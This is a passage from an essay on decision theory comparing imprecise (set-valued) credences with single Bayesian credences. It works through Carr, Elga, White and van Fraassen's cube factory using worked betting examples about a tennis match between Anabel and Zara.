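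Defenders of imprecise credences also disagree about which evidence calls for them. Carr (2019) describes two views in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. On the more common one, evidence is imprecise whenever it doesn't establish an objective chance. Carr thinks this may cover everything short of certainty, because people are hardly ever sure of an exact chance. Other philosophers reserve imprecise credences for evidence that is very thin or strongly conflicting, as when both sides in a trial have argued well. They may have to accept that no sharp line separates these cases from the rest. So an agent persuaded by the complaint must either treat almost everything as ambiguous or draw the line by judgment.

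### Where the set should end

Carr argues that sets of probabilities are open to the same charge of arbitrariness as a single probability. Suppose the evidence about the stranger's bag is said to require the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If that evidence is too vague to single out 0.45, it is hard to see how it could single out 0.8 rather than 0.80001 as the upper limit. Carr notes that Peter Walley more or less conceded this when he wrote that a set meant to describe a state of belief completely needs "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory".

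A defender of ranges could allow several and let each person pick one, but a defender of single credences can also allow several, as Elga's thesis does. The permitted ranges also need a limit. If 0.8 is an acceptable upper end and 0.80001 isn't, the defender of ranges again has to explain why the line falls there. The defender could say that the highest acceptable upper end lies somewhere between 0.75 and 0.85, but would then have to justify 0.85. Giving every distribution a weight would remove the need for a boundary, but an agent with weights can average the distributions into a single credence.

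Carr prefers to keep precise credences and let the agent be uncertain about what it ought to believe. An agent could have a credence of 0.5 that Anabel will win while being very unsure whether its evidence supports 0.5. Carr concludes that if there is no fact about which credence the evidence supports, there is no definite fact about which credence the agent must have, and that this doesn't show that having a precise credence is wrong.

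The best answer to the regress is that the ends of the range are a convenient simplification of something vague. Nobody can name the smallest number of grains that makes a heap, but people can still tell heaps from single grains. An agent might clearly include a probability of 0.5, clearly exclude 0.99, and have no settled view about 0.8. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find the later digits silly, even if the friend protested that leaving them out would throw away information. Giving two rough limits can likewise commit an agent to less than giving one exact number, even if both limits are somewhat arbitrary.

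This seems right as an account of belief. It is less helpful to an agent that follows the MMEU rule, because the agent values each bet at one end of the range, where its opinion is vaguest. If the lowest credible chance that Anabel wins is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, the bet is worth somewhere between −$0.40 and +$0.20, and the agent doesn't know whether to take it. The extra digits in a single credence matter far less. If the friend's number were the chance that Anabel wins, rounding it to 0.505 would change the value of the bet by about a fiftieth of a cent. A Bayesian whose credence is vague between 0.45 and 0.55 values the bet between $1.70 and $2.30 and takes it. The Bayesian would be just as unable to decide as the MMEU agent only if the vague region included 1/6, the chance at which the bet breaks even.

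In *Vague credence*, Lyon (2017) suggests combining the two models. He thinks a precise probability and a range represent different aspects of a credence that is usually vague, and he reports evidence that the combined model can help make a group's pooled credences more accurate. An agent that kept both could use Ellsberg's weighted formula, which depends less on where the range ends. The regress would not matter in practice if a rule led to the same choice for every boundary the agent found acceptable. The MMEU rule does this for some bets but not for this one.

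### Single credences and redescription

A Bayesian also needs a starting credence, which can depend on how the agent describes the problem. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 meter. Suppose the agent can stake $1 to win $5 if the next cube has a side shorter than half a meter, and tries to treat all the possibilities evenly.

| What the agent spreads its credence over evenly | Chance that the side is under half a meter | Value of the bet |
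|---|---|---|
| Length of the side | 1/2 | +$2.00 |
| Area of a face | 1/4 | +$0.50 |
| Volume | 1/8 | −$0.25 |

The verdict changes with the description, as it did for the ambiguous tennis match. An agent with a set of priors could admit all three distributions and refuse the bet. But it could also admit distributions that are uniform over the fourth power of the length, the fifth, and so on. The lowest chance then falls toward zero, and the agent refuses the bet at any odds. So it has to choose which descriptions to admit, just as the Bayesian has to choose one. Once the Bayesian has chosen, though, adding detail doesn't change the value of the bet.

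A single credence is clearly the less arbitrary choice for Anabel and Zara. The agent knows nothing that favors either player, so any range that treats them alike is centered on one half, but the symmetry doesn't determine its width. For the stranger's bag, there is no such symmetry to help choose either a single credence or a range. Showing that there is always one right way to spread credence evenly would largely win the argument for the Bayesian. Roger White has defended the principle of spreading credence evenly, but examples like the cube factory have led many philosophers to doubt that it can always give a single answer.

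Soares's advice to use the middle of the range doesn't avoid the problem. Elga thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range. If the chance of toothpaste is anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, the agent would have to value a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45, but evidence too weak to determine a credence shouldn't determine a price. Midpoints can also be inconsistent. Suppose one of three players must win a tournament and the agent allows every possible set of chances. Each player's range runs from 0 to 1, so the three midpoints are each 0.5 and add up to 1.5, when the players' chances should add up to 1.

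Elga's complaint about exact prices also seems to apply to the MMEU rule. With the same range, an agent following that rule will pay at most $10 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $80. If the evidence is too vague to support a price of $45, it is unclear how it could support prices of $10 and $80.

### Acting on a range

Elga's main argument concerns bets offered in sequence. An agent thinks the chance of rain is between 10 and 80 percent. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows it will be offered A and then B, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga holds that no rational agent would refuse both. A Bayesian never refuses both, because A is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60 percent and B is favourable if it is above 40 percent.

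Elga argued that agents with imprecise credences have no acceptable way to avoid refusing both bets. If their evidence leaves each bet optional, they may turn down A and then B. They could plan to take B whenever they have refused A, but Elga compares such an agent with one that was only ever offered B. Both have the same opinion about rain, care only about money, and stand to gain or lose the same amounts, so he thinks it can't be irrational for only one of them to refuse B.

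Elga originally included the MMEU rule in this criticism, but he withdrew that part in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) after several philosophers corrected him. An agent that follows the rule and can foresee its own choices works backwards. If it takes A, it will also take B, because A alone could be worth as little as −$5 and the pair is worth +$5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, which could be worth −$7.50, and end up with nothing. It therefore takes A and then B. The rule also treats an agent that has refused A exactly like one that was never offered it.

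This fully answers the argument as Elga stated it, but it works only if the agent knows that B is coming. If B is a surprise, the agent will refuse both bets and miss the sure $5, while a Bayesian will take at least one. Elga also notes that the rule can still make an agent pay to avoid information, as it did with Ellsberg's urn. Bradley and Steele (2014) defend imprecise credences more generally in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*. They argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The remaining dispute is about how much consistency rationality requires across a series of choices, which another example of a sure gain won't settle.

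White devised a puzzle in which news moves a fair coin across the line from ordinary risk to ambiguity. Suppose the agent thinks the chance that Anabel is a better player than Zara could be anything from 0 to 1, but a friend knows who is better. The friend writes the better player's name on the heads side of a fair coin and the other name on the tails side, and hides which side is which. The coin lands showing "Anabel", so it has landed heads if Anabel is better and tails if she isn't. If the agent updates every prior, it must now say that the chance of heads could also be anything from 0 to 1. Before the toss it would have paid 50 cents for a bet that returns $1.10 on heads. Now it refuses, and it would also have refused if the coin had shown "Zara".

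A Bayesian's credence in heads may also change, but the direction depends on which name it sees. If its credence that Anabel is better is 0.8, its credence in heads becomes 0.8 when the coin shows "Anabel" and 0.2 when it shows "Zara", and these average to the original one half. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that the agent has learned something important, namely that whether the coin landed heads now depends on a question it knows nothing about. This explains why the agent's opinion of the coin changes, but it makes the worst-case rule look worse, because the agent knew before the toss that it would refuse a favourable bet whichever name it saw.

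Even if White and Elga are both wrong about belief, it doesn't follow that an agent should guard against the worst case. Someone can accept a set of priors and prefer one act to another only when it has the higher expected value under every prior. If Anabel's chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value of the bet on her is between −$0.40 and +$4.40, so this agent may accept or decline it and can decide on other grounds. Defenders of the MMEU rule need a separate argument for caution, because the claim that a single credence is too precise doesn't justify it.

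### How the proposals compare

The table sets the proposals for drawing the line beside the Bayesian's refusal to draw one.

| What makes an uncertainty ambiguous | Needs a free number? | Covers one-off events? | Survives redescription? | Can data reduce the ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single credence) | Yes, the starting credence | Yes | Yes, once the credence is fixed | There is none to reduce |
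| No known chance | No, but needs a choice of comparable cases | Only by calling nearly all of them ambiguous | No | Yes, if the cases are alike |
| Weak evidence | Yes, a cut-off | Only if evidence can rank the possible chances | Only partly | Yes |
| An opponent controls it | Yes, a credence that there is one, unless this is obvious | Yes | Yes | Yes, by revealing whether anyone interferes |
| The agent can't model it | Yes, the width of each hypothesis | Yes, but the guarantees matter mainly in the long run | No | Yes, if mistakes aren't fatal |
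| The alternatives all exist | No, unless the agent ignores unlikely branches | Yes, if the alternatives exist | Yes | Not for future quantum events |
| The agent's choices show aversion to it | No, its preferences supply the numbers | Yes | Not reliably | Only if its preferences respond |

The tests based on opponents and on existing alternatives hold up best when a situation is redescribed, because describing a match in more detail doesn't create an enemy or a second Anabel. But the mix of balls in Ellsberg's urn is ordinary risk under both tests, unless someone has rigged the urn or it holds different balls in different branches. The proposals that treat the mix as ambiguous depend on a number, a choice of description or the agent's own taste.

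Different results would help different proposals. Whether the chances are known would be a better criterion if someone found a principled way to decide which cases are comparable. A cut-off for evidence would be easier to defend if it followed from the agent's aims rather than statistical custom. A guarantee that applied to a single decision would greatly strengthen the case for guarding against what the agent can't model. Preferences would be a better guide if answers stayed the same when questions were repeated, though preferences still wouldn't help an agent that hasn't formed any.

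A contest between agents with different lines would be of limited use, because whoever runs it has to choose the mix of matches, and that choice favors some agents over others. If Anabel is equally likely to be in any of her four conditions, the agents that accept the bet gain $2 a match on average. If the bookmaker offers the bet only when she is the weaker player on a bad day, they lose 40 cents. A long record of real bets avoids this problem for similar bets in the future, but not for a decision that nobody has faced before.

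### Trying several lines

An agent can evaluate a decision under several lines and check whether the choice changes. With a $1 stake on Anabel, the Bayesian accepts if a win earns more than $1. An agent that treats her skill as ambiguous needs more than $4, and one that also treats her form as ambiguous needs more than $9. All three refuse if the bookmaker offers 50 cents, and all three accept at $20. The line affects the decision only when the offer is between $1 and $9.

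The agent still has to decide which lines to try. If it includes the one that treats everything as ambiguous, no bet it could lose will be acceptable under every line. The test also doesn't produce a new rule for cases where the lines lead to different choices. An agent that accepts a bet only if it is acceptable under every line will choose exactly as it would using only the most cautious line on its list.

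An agent can still use the disagreement to decide what to find out. At $5, the agent that averages over Anabel's form accepts and the agent that treats it as ambiguous refuses. Both could watch her warm up. If she is having a good day, her chance is at least 0.3 even if she is the worse player, so the bet is worth at least 80 cents and both accept. If she is having a bad day, her chance might be only 0.1, so both refuse. The Bayesian would still accept, because it gives her an even chance of being the better player, which makes the bet worth $1.40. Watching her warm up would settle the two agents' dispute about her form, but both would still disagree with the Bayesian about whether to average over her skill.
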